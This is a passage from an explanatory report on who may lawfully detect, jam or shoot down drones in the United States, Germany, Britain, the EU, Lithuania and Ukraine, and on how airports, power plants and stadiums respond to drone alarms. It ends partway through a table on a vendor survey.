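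| Nets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flights stopped | With parachute or tow |
| Interceptor drones that ram or explode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flights stopped | Last resort |
| Guns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With care | No | No |
| Lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With care | Flights stopped | Last resort |
| High-power microwaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With care | Flights stopped, no aircraft in the beam | Last resort |

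## Who may jam or shoot down a drone in the United States

In the United States, the private owner of a power plant, stadium or airport may look for drones but may not jam one, take control of it or shoot it down, even over the owner's own land. Some federal agencies have had the power to do this since 2018. State and local police gained it in December 2025, but only officers who have completed federal training may use it, and only with approved equipment. By July 2026 the FBI had trained 61 officers.

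### Why a site owner may not act

The federal laws that restrict stopping a drone were written to protect aircraft, computers, private communications and radio, and most are older than the consumer drone. Together they cover every method described in the previous section. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes most of the conflicts between these methods and the laws. The federal rule for police, the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, lists the statutes from which trained officers now have relief.

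| Law | What it forbids | Methods affected | Lifted for trained police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destruction (18 U.S.C. 32) | Damaging or destroying an aircraft | Nets, interceptors, guns, lasers, microwaves | Yes |
| Aircraft piracy (49 U.S.C. 46502) | Seizing control of an aircraft | Protocol takeover | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Entering or damaging a computer without permission | Protocol takeover | Yes |
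| Satellite interference (18 U.S.C. 1367) | Disrupting satellite signals | Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of communications | Receivers that read a drone's video or commands | Yes |
| Pen/Trap statute | Recording signalling data without a court order | Receivers that log a drone's identifiers | Yes |
| Section 333 of the Communications Act | Interfering with authorised radio communications | Jamming | Not expressly |

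Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down risks up to 20 years in prison under the same statute that protects airliners. Jamming a drone can violate section 333 of the Communications Act, which prohibits interference with authorized radio communications. The section covers Wi-Fi as well as licensed broadcasters, and a drone jammer works on many of the same frequencies as Wi-Fi. In 2014 Marriott paid $600,000 to settle an investigation into the blocking of guests' Wi-Fi hotspots at one of its hotels. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, holds that section 333 binds private parties and state and local governments but not the federal government, and explains why in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026).

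Detecting a drone can be illegal too. Radars, cameras and microphones don't intercept anyone's communications, but a radio receiver may. The Department of Justice advises users to check whether a device collects the content of communications or only signalling data. A receiver that displays the drone's video collects content, while one that logs its serial number probably collects signalling data. Even collecting signalling data may require a court order unless an exception applies.

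For years, owners could not find out for certain what the law allowed. AVweb's *Agencies Issue Advisory On Drone Detection Tech* describes a federal advisory warning private organisations and police that selling, possessing or using drone detection equipment might be an offence. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the Justice Department's analysis of the surveillance laws "cursory and flawed" and complains that the department refused to clarify it.

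In December 2025, Congress exempted trained police, but not private owners, from both surveillance laws. A private site's lawyers therefore still have to judge whether a particular receiver is legal. They must also check state law, which the federal advisory does not cover.

### From federal agencies to local police

The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018, now section 124n of title 6 of the US Code, first gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power to stop drones. It let them detect, seize and destroy drones that threatened certain facilities and assets, without breaking the criminal laws in the table. The Defense Department has separate authority for its own sites.

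The 2018 power was temporary, and Congress extended it for short periods. One extension ran only from 30 September to 18 November 2023, according to Senate testimony by the law professor Donohue (2025). In these years, local police could act only if a federal agency deputised them, for example as members of an FBI task force.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025, allows the two departments to act when necessary to enforce the law or protect the public, as well as to defend a listed facility. It also allows state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies to act against a credible threat to people, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons. Their authority ends on 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews it.

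Donohue had warned of possible violations of free speech and of the protection against unreasonable searches. The police rule partly addresses those concerns. Officers may not treat constitutionally protected activity, such as a protest, as a sign of a threat. They must normally delete intercepted control signals within 180 days, and they may not use counter-drone powers solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

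On 9 November 2026, after the laser incidents in Texas, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on safety reviews. DefenseScoop reports that they have not published its text. Nothing they have announced gives local police or site owners any new power.

### What police must do before an event

The rule for police took effect on 1 July 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies now, but the departments may revise it after considering public comments. A sheriff's office that wanted to use the rule to protect a stadium would have to start well over a month before the first game.

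An agency would first adopt a written policy, have a lawyer review it, and name a senior official to approve operations. Its officers would then need certificates. The Detection and Warning Certification, earned through a free online course and test, covers the use of receivers that need an exemption from the surveillance laws. It also lets officers confiscate a drone that is no longer flying. The Mitigation Certification requires two weeks of training at the FBI's national training centre in Alabama, and the officer must also hold the FAA's ordinary certificate for commercial drone pilots. It covers only the types of technology on which the officer has qualified.

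The sheriff's office notifies the FBI, DHS, the FAA and the FCC through a single federal portal at least 30 days before the operation. At least seven days before, it sends a detailed operations plan signed by the approving official and a lawyer. The plan lists the equipment down to the software version, the operators, the aircraft expected nearby, and what the team will do with a drone that might be carrying a bomb. The office can file later if it could not have known in time, but it must explain why.

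The FBI and DHS check the plan for conflicts with federal operations but do not approve or reject it. The FAA and FCC have more authority, because the office must coordinate the airspace with the FAA and have FCC permission for anything that transmits. If a federal counter-drone team is working at the same event, that team leads.

A normal plan lasts up to 30 days. For a prison, a power plant or a stadium with a regular season, the approving official can authorise up to 365 days at a time. This reduces paperwork, but the agency must still coordinate each event with the FAA and FCC.

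### When police may stop a drone

Before acting, the officer must judge that a reasonable person with the same training would see a credible threat. Relevant signs include a flight in restricted airspace, an approach towards the protected site, an attached object or a pilot's failure to respond to a warning. Something about the drone in the air at that moment must support the judgement, so past intrusions alone are not enough, though they may be when combined with a new detection at the same place.

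That is a fairly low threshold, given that nearly all drones near civilian sites are harmless. The separate proportionality test provides most of the protection for bystanders. Officers must use the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the pilot first if they have the time and equipment. They may not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does, including through falling debris, loss of communications and risks to aircraft. Over a crowd, taking control of a drone is therefore much easier to justify than jamming it, which may make it fall.

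The certified officer has to give the command personally. A supervisor can order the officer not to act, but can't order the officer to act if the officer thinks the legal tests are not met. The rule doesn't name automatic weapons or jammers, but requiring a person to give the command appears to exclude pre-delegated engagement, in which a machine jams or fires by itself once set conditions are met.

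The officer or a colleague must also make reasonable efforts to check that the target is not a known, authorised aircraft. If this rule had existed and applied to soldiers, it might have stopped them from shooting down the border agency's own drone near Fort Hancock.

The agency must tell the FAA what it is doing and where within five minutes of switching on the equipment, or as soon as practicable. It reports again when it stops. The first report comes after jamming has begun, so preventing interference with airliners depends on the coordination done weeks earlier. The report can still help controllers understand a pilot's sudden navigation problem.

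These procedures suit the short warning times at a civilian site because a certified officer already on duty with the equipment running doesn't have to call anyone for permission. An officer who arrives after the alarm will probably be too late.

If a drone poses an imminent risk to life and there is no time to coordinate, trained officers may act first and send the notifications within two hours. All agencies must report any mitigation within 48 hours. Anyone who knowingly skips the federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation.

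### Whether police may stop a drone that uses no radio

The rule refers to two lists of authorised technologies, which six federal bodies maintain together, and names none in its own text. The Authorized Technologies List gives the permitted categories, and the Authorized Systems List gives the approved makes and models within them. Both are on an FBI portal open to police, intelligence and military personnel but not to the public, so a stadium owner would have to ask the local police what is on the lists.

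In the best public description of the first list of permitted technologies, MeriTalk reporter Perez writes that the departments expected it to include three categories: radio detection that intercepts control signals, radio disruption, and manipulation of radio protocols, which includes taking over a drone. These categories don't include nets, interceptor drones or guns. The SAFER SKIES Act itself limits local police to listed technologies, so an agency can't avoid the limit by arguing that the rule is too strict.

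If the list still contains only those categories, local police acting under their own authority have no lawful way to stop a drone that is flown over a fibre-optic cable or steers entirely by onboard vision. It is less clear whether they could lawfully stop one that follows satellite waypoints. The rule defines jamming to include jamming navigation signals, so equipment that blocks satellite reception could fall within the radio disruption category. But each transmitting model on the systems list must first pass a review of its effects on aviation and other radio users, and wide-area satellite jammers would have trouble passing it, at least for use near an airport.

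Parts of the rule clearly deal with physical methods. An officer needs a Mitigation Certification to catch a flying drone with a net, or even by hand. Other provisions cover notice to the FAA about methods that don't use radio, and extra training when a new category is added to the list. These provisions would apply to nets if the list allowed them, but they don't authorise their use.

The emergency exception doesn't fill the gap either, because it waives only advance coordination, and the agency still needs certified officers and authorised equipment. An officer who fired a shotgun at an armed drone would not automatically be guilty of a crime. Breaking the rule doesn't by itself remove the Act's protection from prosecution, and the Attorney General would decide whether that protection applied. But the Act itself also limits which technologies may be used, so the protection is a poor basis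 for a site's defence plan.

The lists don't apply to federal officers or to local officers whom they deputise and supervise. The realistic lawful defence against drones without a radio link is therefore a team of these officers with a physical method of stopping them already in place, but few sites can expect to have such a team on an ordinary day.

### The shortage of trained officers

The FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each officer belonged to one agency, at least 31 agencies had only one trained officer. Keeping one operator at a site around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and sick leave, so all 61 officers together could have staffed about 14 posts.

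The centre reportedly plans to train about 150 people a year. At that rate, it would train about 825 more by the end of 2031, when the authority expires, while the country has around 18,000 police agencies. The FBI could speed this up by letting other federal training centres teach the course, which the rule allows, and officers who will work only at prisons can take a shorter course. The Congressional Research Service also lists the cost of sending officers away for two weeks as a possible barrier. Agencies can now use two federal police grant programmes to buy approved equipment, but a small force may find that sparing an officer for training is harder than buying a jammer.

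Sharing officers would help more than any plausible increase in training. A trained agency may protect sites in a neighbouring agency's area under a written agreement, and several counties could share a standing team. Sharing works well for scheduled events such as football games, because the team knows where to be. It suits power plants poorly, because they need protection at all hours and are often far apart.

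Private companies cannot make up the shortfall. A contractor may maintain the equipment and train officers on it, but may not operate a mitigation system, judge whether a threat is credible or give the command to stop a drone. The rule treats "turnkey" and managed services as violations if the contractor is in control in practice. An agency would put its accreditation at risk if its officer only approved the decisions of a company's operator.

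### The dispute over police jamming

The SAFER SKIES Act lifts six of the seven laws in the table but doesn't mention section 333. On 2 July 2026 the FCC tried to close this and several related gaps with four decisions. It gave police temporary permission to transmit, let manufacturers import and sell them approved equipment, ruled that section 333 would not make them liable, and set terms on which private companies could test jammers.

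CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider all four decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), its arguments concern the risk of interference and the FCC's power to make the decisions.

To limit interference, CTIA wants police jamming to be secondary to licensed services and to begin with a closely monitored pilot programme. It also wants a "stop buzzer", a contact who can shut a jammer down at once if it disrupts a network, and a requirement that police notify or coordinate with the affected licence holders. These requests are modest, given that federal agencies evaluate each listed transmitter for interference but can't predict everything that will happen in a full stadium. The rule also sends advance notice to government bodies but not to the mobile operators whose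 customers might lose service.

The legal arguments are more evenly matched. The FCC concedes that the Act contains no express exemption from section 333. It relies instead on derivative immunity, the idea that a party acting on behalf of the federal government, or under its oversight, shares the government's exemption. The FCC argues that local police qualify because they have federal training, approved equipment and reporting duties. CTIA replies that the immunity covers only agents of the federal government, and that local police act independently. The rule gives CTIA some support, because it describes police at a shared event as acting under their "own certified authority" and says that federal reviewers neither approve nor reject operations.

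The police may have a better and simpler argument. The Act lets them disrupt a drone by interfering with its radio control, and it would be odd for Congress to grant that power while leaving an older, more general law to forbid its use. CTIA can answer that Congress listed the laws it wanted to set aside and left this one out. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

Radio users and users of counter-drone equipment had already disagreed in this way when the FCC asked for comments in April. The National Sheriffs' Association and others said the missing exemption left police unsure of their position. The GPS Innovation Alliance, which represents the satellite-navigation industry, urged the FCC not to loosen the laws against harmful interference. The FCC invited oppositions to CTIA's petitions by 14 September and replies by 29 September. The petitions do not suspend the four decisions,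 which remain in force unless the FCC or a court changes them.

The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) granted permission to transmit for 180 days from 2 July, so the permission expires around 29 December 2026 unless the FCC renews or replaces it. The FCC can also withdraw it earlier without a hearing. Jamming and takeover both require transmitting, and they were the only ways of stopping a drone expected on the first technologies list, so local police would lose both if the permission lapsed. An agency planning to cover a game in January should get written confirmation that it may still transmit.

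The FCC's permission is also narrower than the police rule, because it covers only models on the systems list. The rule lets officers use any model in a category that has no listed systems yet, once they have had the manufacturer's training. An agency could therefore buy an unlisted jammer, comply with the rule and still have no right to use it. Deputised officers avoid part of this problem because the FCC treats them as federal agents, who do not need its waivers on sale, import and equipment approval.

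### What a private owner may do today

An owner can build a good detection system and slow an intruder down, but only the authorities may stop a drone in flight.

| Action | May a private owner do it? |
|---|---|
| Use cameras, microphones and Remote ID receivers | Yes |
| Use radar | Yes, with any FCC licence it needs |
| Use a receiver that reads control signals | Only after legal advice |
| Find the pilot and ask them to land | Yes |
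| Fix netting to a building or structure | Yes, subject to building and safety rules |
| Jam, spoof or take over a drone | No |
| Net, ram, shoot or burn a drone in flight | No |
| Hire a company to do any of those things | No |

Fixed netting over a transformer can stop a small drone whether or not the drone uses radio, but this option is easy to overlook. The rule distinguishes putting up a barrier, which a pilot has a duty to avoid, from catching a drone in the air, and it does not require certification for a barrier.

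Owners also need to be careful about what they share with the police. Officers may not rely on control signals that someone intercepted without the legal right to do so, so they couldn't use a pilot's exact location if the owner found it with an unlawful receiver. Police can freely share radar and camera data with owners but, with few exceptions, not what they learn by intercepting a drone's control link, so a site shouldn't assume that a nearby police system will show its guards where the pilot is.

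Some infrastructure owners can qualify for the new powers themselves. A city or public authority runs most large American airports, and an airport with its own police department can apply to use the powers like any other local force. The American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE, 2026) notes that airports are among the critical infrastructure that police may protect. Companies that run prisons under government contract also fall within the Act's definition of a correctional agency. A power company's guards cannot qualify, however well trained they are.

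FAA flight restrictions can help an owner even though they do not stop a drone. The FAA bans most flights within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of large stadiums during major football and baseball games, and drones need its permission to fly in controlled airspace around airports. In 2016 Congress told the agency to let owners of other fixed sites, such as power plants and refineries, apply for limits on nearby drone flights. The FAA missed its deadline by years, and in June 2025 an executive order told it to propose a rule promptly. Owners should ask the FAA whether they can apply yet. Violating a restriction would be a clear offence for police to investigate and one sign of a credible threat, but the owner would not be entitled to enforce the restriction.

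The most useful step for many owners is to ask a trained police agency for protection now, in writing, even if it is likely to refuse. Agencies must report every request from an airport or infrastructure owner, including whether they met it and, if not, why. The FBI will use this information to advise Congress on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how to extend counter-drone powers to owners.

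## Who may jam or shoot down a drone in Europe and elsewhere

Germany, Britain and the United States leave stopping drones to public authorities, and a power company that jammed one would probably break the law. Ukraine, by contrast, lets some companies run their own air-defence teams. European countries differ more in what they let soldiers do. German soldiers may shoot at a drone over a civilian site only to prevent a catastrophe, unless a foreign state sent it. Lithuanian soldiers may shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace.

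### German police come first

In Germany, the federal police deal with drones over railways and airports, and the police of the 16 states deal with most others. *Neutralisierung privater und gewerblicher Drohnen durch den Staat* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a briefing by the federal parliament's research service, found that only two states had a specific drone-defence power in October 2025. Hesse introduced the first in December 2024, and Rhineland-Palatinate adopted the same wording two months later. Police in both states may use technical means against a drone, its controls or its radio link if other ways of averting the danger would be hopeless or much harder.

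Bavaria followed with *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Drohnenüberflügen in Bayern* (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2025). Its police act now expressly allows direct force as well as technical means, under *Art. 29a Einsatz technischer Mittel gegen unbemannte Luftfahrtsysteme oder Fahrzeugsysteme*. The permission to use force matters for drones that have no radio link to jam. A legal commentary cited in the research briefing argues that Hesse's wording does not cover weapons. An officer there would have to satisfy separate rules on the use of force before shooting.

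In October 2025, police in the other states mostly had to rely on a general clause, which lets them take whatever measures are necessary against a specific danger. This gives them flexibility but little legal certainty. Under German constitutional law, parliaments should write specific rules for measures that police use often. According to the briefing, courts and scholars had hardly discussed how counter-drone methods fit the existing police laws.

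German telecommunications law also requires a frequency assignment for jamming, although authorities such as the police may qualify for an exemption. German police therefore seem to have a clearer path to an exemption from radio law than American police, whose right to jam is still disputed.

Equipment is a bigger problem than legal powers in many places. German state police usually lack the means to stop drones, according to Wacket's *Bundesrat billigt mehr Bundeswehr-Kompetenzen bei Drohnen-Bekämpfung* (2026). The federal police plan to expand their counter-drone unit to 300 officers (Bundestag, *Investitionen in die Drohnenabwehr*, 2026). In September 2026 the opposition Greens called for uniform national rules (Bundestag, *Grüne wollen bundeseinheitliche Regelungen zur Drohnenabwehr*, 2026).

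### Why an empty aircraft changes the constitutional argument

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the air force shoot down an aircraft intended for use as a weapon against people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that shooting down a hijacked airliner would violate human dignity by using the innocent people on board as mere objects to save others. German constitutional law treats dignity as absolute, so the state may not weigh the lives of a hundred passengers against those of thousands of people on the ground.

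This objection does not apply to a drone, because it has nobody on board. The court said in 2006 that the power would have been compatible with the right to life and human dignity if soldiers had used it only against unmanned aircraft or aircraft carrying nobody but the attackers. The state may weigh the risk to people under the drone against the harm the drone would do. *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) concludes that this weighing largely rules out shooting a drone down over a densely populated area.

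The court had a separate objection to the use of soldiers. For historical reasons, the constitution tightly limits what the armed forces may do inside Germany. The court held in 2006 that soldiers helping the police in a disaster could not use specifically military weapons. It relaxed this rule in 2012, but only for events of catastrophic proportions. Parliament cannot lower that threshold with an ordinary law, even for drones.

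German soldiers now have four legal bases for dealing with a drone at home.

| Legal basis | When it applies | What soldiers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting their own sites | A drone of any origin threatens a base or its work | Stop it, by force if necessary |
| National defence | A foreign state is responsible for the flight | Use proportionate military force |
| Technical assistance | The police or another authority asks for help | Lend equipment and share tracking data |
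| Preventing a catastrophe | An "especially grave accident" is imminent | Jam or shoot, under the 2026 amendment |

Acting in national defence does not require a catastrophe, but someone has to establish who sent the drone, and the launch site alone is not enough to do that. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that a drone flown from a field in Brandenburg could count as an external threat if the pilot is a foreign intelligence officer, but would be a matter for the police if the pilot is a hobbyist.

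The briefing raises the option of presuming the armed forces responsible when a drone's origin is in doubt. This would save time, but because most suspicious drones are of uncertain origin, it could put soldiers in charge of a large share of ordinary police work. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) proposes a more workable division for reconnaissance drones, in which the armed forces protect military sites and state police protect civilian ones.

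### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under Germany's old law, soldiers trying to prevent a catastrophe could force an aircraft off course, make it land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots, but they could not shoot at it. These measures depend on frightening a pilot, and a drone following preset waypoints would fly on. The previous government drafted a fix in January 2025, *Formulierungshilfe Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2025), but parliament did not pass it before the election.

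The new government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), lets soldiers use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against drones. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2026) unchanged on 26 February 2026, and the upper house did not block it on 6 March. By June, the armed forces' guide, *Rechtslage Inland* (Bundeswehr, 2026), treated the gaps in the law as closed.

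According to the government's explanation of the bill, force may be used only when the circumstances suggest that somebody means to use the drone against human life or a critical facility, and when nothing else can avert the danger. Its examples are an attack on a crowd, a liquefied-gas terminal or a power facility. An unexplained camera drone over a substation would not normally meet these conditions.

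The amendment also speeds up the decision. Previously the defence minister had to consult the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides alone, at the request of the affected state, and can delegate the decision to a commander. That could save a lot of time against a long-range drone, but it would help little against a camera drone that arrives 100 seconds after detection, unless soldiers were already in place with their orders. The German government says that the armed forces keep no units on standby for such requests, except at some major events. The new power is therefore much more useful for protecting a summit than for protecting a power plant on an ordinary night.

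The faster procedure is also limited to disasters within one state. If the danger extends to several states, the whole federal cabinet has to decide, as the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2013. The bill's explanation mentions simultaneous drone attacks in several places, which could easily require this slower procedure.

Who operates the jammer also matters. The armed forces may lend one to the police as technical assistance, even when no catastrophe is threatened. The parliamentary briefing, written before the amendment, suggested that soldiers who disrupted a drone's satellite navigation might still be giving technical assistance, but the government's explanation lists jamming by soldiers among the measures reserved for an especially grave accident. Police who want help with ordinary drones should therefore borrow the equipment and learn to use it themselves.

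Opposition parties criticised the bill, according to *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Bundestag, 2026), the home-affairs committee's report. The Left Party argued that it exceeded the constitutional limits on using soldiers at home and would discourage police forces from buying their own equipment. It also said that shooting down a drone would not avert the danger if it carried chemical, biological or radioactive material. That is a good reason to prefer a controlled landing in such cases, but most drones with explosives would do far less harm crashing in an empty field than hitting a crowd. The Greens said that the bill changed almost nothing and left the federal government and the states free to blame each other. They were largely right about everyday drone flights, but they underrated the change for major events, where soldiers can now act against an attack.

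The amendment's criminal provision punishes people who enter the secure part of an airport without permission, normally with up to two years in prison and with up to five in aggravated cases. The provision does not mention drones, although Wacket wrote in an early report that steering a drone into an airport's airspace would become a crime with up to five years in prison. Drone pilots who endanger air traffic can face prosecution under the general criminal code.

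### What German site owners may do

Infrastructure owners in Germany have no explicit legal right to detect drones or stop them. When the Bundestag passed the amendment, it asked the government to examine whether operators of critical infrastructure should have both rights. The committee that drafted this request said the police could not always react quickly enough to protect every site.

Germany's civil code sometimes allows people to damage another person's property to avert a danger. A guard who netted a drone about to drop a bomb might have a good defence, but the Bundestag committee found it unclear how far such rules reach. They are an even weaker basis for jamming, since the guard would also need permission to transmit. Liability is also unsettled if a company brings down a drone and injures somebody outside its fence. The far-right AfD wanted any new law to allow operators to act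 but not require them to.

On 4 September 2026, after a series of attacks on the power grid and other targets, the interior ministry said that talks with the states were still under way. *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) says the talks cover which measures to reserve for the authorities and which ones operators could carry out themselves or through a contractor. A new law on protecting critical infrastructure took effect in March, but operators did not yet have to register or take specific measures under it because the government had not issued the regulation defining which sites count as critical.

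German aviation rules forbid drone flights over or within 100 m of power plants, industrial sites and certain other facilities without the consent of the operator or the responsible authority. American owners of such sites generally have no similar right to refuse consent. Police can investigate a breach of the German rules, but guards have almost no time to react to a drone that is only 100 m away.

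### British police powers and the plan for defence sites

British police got most of their drone powers from the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021. An officer who has reasonable grounds to believe a drone is involved in an offence can order the pilot to land it, and refusing is a crime. For certain offences, such as illegal flights near airports, police can also search people and vehicles for a drone without a warrant. These powers work well against a careless hobbyist nearby, but they are useless if police can't find the pilot.

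The 2021 Act also widened the Police Act 1997, under which senior officers can authorise interference with property or radio signals. Police can now get this authorisation for a range of drone offences as well as serious crime. It can cover jamming or taking control of a drone. For a planned event, officers can get it in advance, which avoids most of the delay.

A private owner cannot apply for this authorisation. Deliberate jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and damaging a drone may be criminal damage or an aviation security offence. Anyone may use reasonable force to prevent a crime, but an owner would be unwise to rely on persuading a court afterwards that the drone was dangerous. Radar and cameras are generally lawful if the radar has any licence it needs. Using receivers that read a drone's communications can breach interception law, much as it can in the United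 States.

The government has concentrated on military bases. The Ministry of Defence counted 266 reported drone incidents near its sites in 2025, up from 126 the year before. The Armed Forces Bill, introduced in January 2026, would let authorised defence personnel stop drones that threaten defence sites, without waiting for the police. They can use these powers only after Parliament has passed the Bill and ministers have brought them into force, so staff at bases should check both before changing their procedures.

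John Healey, then defence secretary, said in October 2025 that the government would consider extending the protection to other sites, such as civilian airports. Airports currently depend on the police to stop drones. They would need different rules from a remote training ground, because stopping a drone near an airport could endanger airliners.

### What the European Union adds

The European Commission published its Action Plan on Drone and Counter-Drone Security on 11 February 2026. The plan is a policy document, so it gives nobody a new power to jam or shoot down drones. It covers preparedness, detection, coordinated responses and defence readiness. Its measures include drone detection through 5G networks, stricter rules for identifying drones, common testing of counter-drone equipment and joint purchasing.

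Most of the money comes from existing programmes for border security, research and defence. The largest source for equipment is SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans that can pay for counter-drone systems. Only governments can borrow from it, so a stadium or a private power company would benefit only if its government bought equipment to protect it.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which decide whether police, soldiers or site owners may stop a drone. Countries can send counter-drone units to help each other, as Germany and several others did to protect the European summits in Copenhagen in autumn 2025, but visiting forces need the host country's consent and have to respect its law.

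EU rules for radio equipment in effect keep jammers off the ordinary market, but they exempt equipment used only for defence or public security. A separate EU directive requires operators of critical facilities to assess risks and take protective measures. These operators may therefore have to prepare for drones without being legally allowed to stop them.

### Wider powers in Lithuania and Ukraine

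In July 2025 two Russian drones crossed into Lithuania from Belarus, and one carried explosives. Two months later parliament widened the army's powers to shoot down drones that violate Lithuanian airspace. Soldiers no longer need to establish that a drone is armed or about to attack.

This saves the time needed under German law to attribute the drone and judge whether a catastrophe is imminent, but it also increases the risk of destroying a harmless drone that has strayed off course. That risk is easier to accept near a hostile border, where few lawful drones fly, than over a city full of delivery drones. The change did not give power companies or airport operators the same right.

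Ukraine has gone furthest in involving private operators. In late 2025 its government began a pilot programme that lets companies with critical infrastructure form their own air-defence teams. The teams can shoot down drones, but they work within the air force's command system and do not choose targets independently. In peacetime, a private team would have trouble identifying friendly aircraft and judging a drone's purpose. Ukraine's teams avoid these problems because the air force can warn them of friendly aircraft, and a Shahed heading for a power plant is almost certainly attacking it. A German or British operator could use the same equipment, but it would lack the military's information about nearby aircraft, and its airspace would still be open to civilian flights.

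The table gives the usual legal position for drones at civilian sites. The damage column covers bystanders hurt by a drone or its debris. It is less certain than the other columns because it rests mostly on general liability law.

| Country | Who may detect | Who may jam | Who may shoot | May a private operator do any of these? | Who pays for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Police and armed forces; no explicit right for operators | Police; soldiers to prevent a catastrophe or in national defence | Police under their rules on force; soldiers in the same cases as for jamming | Detection is legally uncertain; no clear right to jam or shoot | The drone's keeper; usually the state if police action harms an uninvolved person |
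| United Kingdom | Police, armed forces and site owners, within interception law | Police with authorisation; defence personnel at defence sites once the new powers are in force | Police in an emergency or with authorisation; defence personnel as for jamming | Detection only | The drone's owner or pilot; the police if they were negligent |
| Lithuania | Police, armed forces and site owners, within radio and privacy law | Police and armed forces | Armed forces, including against drones that only violate airspace; police within their own powers | Detection only; the 2025 change added no power to stop drones | The drone's operator, if anyone can find them; possibly the state |
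| Ukraine | Armed forces, police and approved company teams | Armed forces and other authorised services | Armed forces and approved company teams | Yes, in the pilot programme and under air force command | State aid covers some homes; owners can register losses for future claims against Russia |

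## Protecting airports, power plants, stadiums and cities

Airports, power plants, stadiums and cities can all buy the same sensors, but in most countries their owners aren't allowed to stop a drone. They differ in how they can respond without interfering with it. An airport can suspend flights, but a stadium can't empty its stands in the 100 seconds of warning that detection might give. A power plant has to keep running, so it relies on strong buildings or on the rest of the grid.

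| Site | What needs protecting | Usual equipment | Who decides | First response to an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Aircraft taking off and landing | Radio receivers, radar, cameras | Duty manager, controllers and police | Warn pilots, hold flights | Rarely able to stop a drone or prove that it has gone |
| Nuclear plant | Reactor, spent fuel and their cooling | Guards and cameras, sometimes drone sensors | Security supervisor | Raise the alert level, call the police | Guards may not stop a drone |
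| Substation | Transformers | Fence, alarms, sometimes cameras | Remote control room | Check cameras, call the police | Usually nobody there |
| Stadium | The crowd | Radio and Remote ID receivers, teams on foot or in cars | Police or federal commander | Send a team to the pilot | Finding pilots takes many people and fails if the drone emits no signal |
| City | Selected sites and events | Mobile teams, police drones | Police | Depends on the site | Too large to cover |

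### Airports: closing and reopening a runway

Most civilian airports that have counter-drone equipment can only detect drones. Reuters attributes this to strict rules and the danger jamming would pose to aircraft.

Procedures vary, but an alarm usually starts with a report from a pilot, a controller or a sensor. The tower warns crews and holds departures. Aircraft about to land may continue, climb away or divert, depending on where the drone seems to be. Meanwhile, the duty manager and the police compare the report with the sensor tracks, point a camera at the reported position and send a patrol to look for the drone's operator. If the report seems credible, the airport closes the runway. An airport with two widely spaced runways can sometimes keep the other open.

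Reopening is harder because the manager needs evidence that nothing is there. One simple rule is to wait for a set period without a new sighting, but false reports can stretch a closure badly under that rule. If false reports arrive at random, m minutes apart on average, and the airport waits for T quiet minutes, then:

expected closure = m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

Suppose an airport reopens only after 30 minutes without a drone report. If false reports come in every 30 minutes on average, it stays shut for about 52 minutes, and if they come in every 10 minutes, for more than three hours, even if there was never a drone. Gatwick had this problem in 2018. Good sensors help because the manager can discount a report that radar, receivers and cameras all contradict, without restarting the 30-minute wait.

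The Gatwick closure also gives a rough estimate of the cost of a false alarm. EasyJet said the closure cost it £15 million and affected about 82,000 of its customers. At the same cost per passenger, the total for all 140,000 passengers would be about £26 million, or roughly £850,000 for each hour of the closure. The first half-hour probably costs less, since aircraft can wait on the ground or circle.

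A missed drone could cost far more than a closure, but it is much less likely to cost anything. Suppose that losing an airliner with 180 people on board counts as a loss of £500 million. A half-hour closure at the Gatwick rate costs about £430,000, so closing is worthwhile if it averts a crash risk greater than about one in 1,200. The risk from a single unconfirmed sighting is almost certainly lower, because the drone has to be real, it has to hit an aircraft, and the collision has to bring the aircraft down. No small drone is known to have brought down an airliner. A confirmed drone on the approach path, a police warning, or an armed drone like the one at Leipzig/Halle in August 2026 is a much stronger reason to close. For an ordinary sighting, this calculation supports pausing flights briefly while staff check, and resuming quickly if they find nothing.

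### A vendor's survey of 23 operators

Many operators seem unprepared even to do the checking. In *DroneShield warns airports lack counter-drone plans*, Tarre (2026) reports a survey of 23 operators of airports, prisons, ports and other infrastructure in several regions. DroneShield, which ran the survey, sells counter-drone equipment.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
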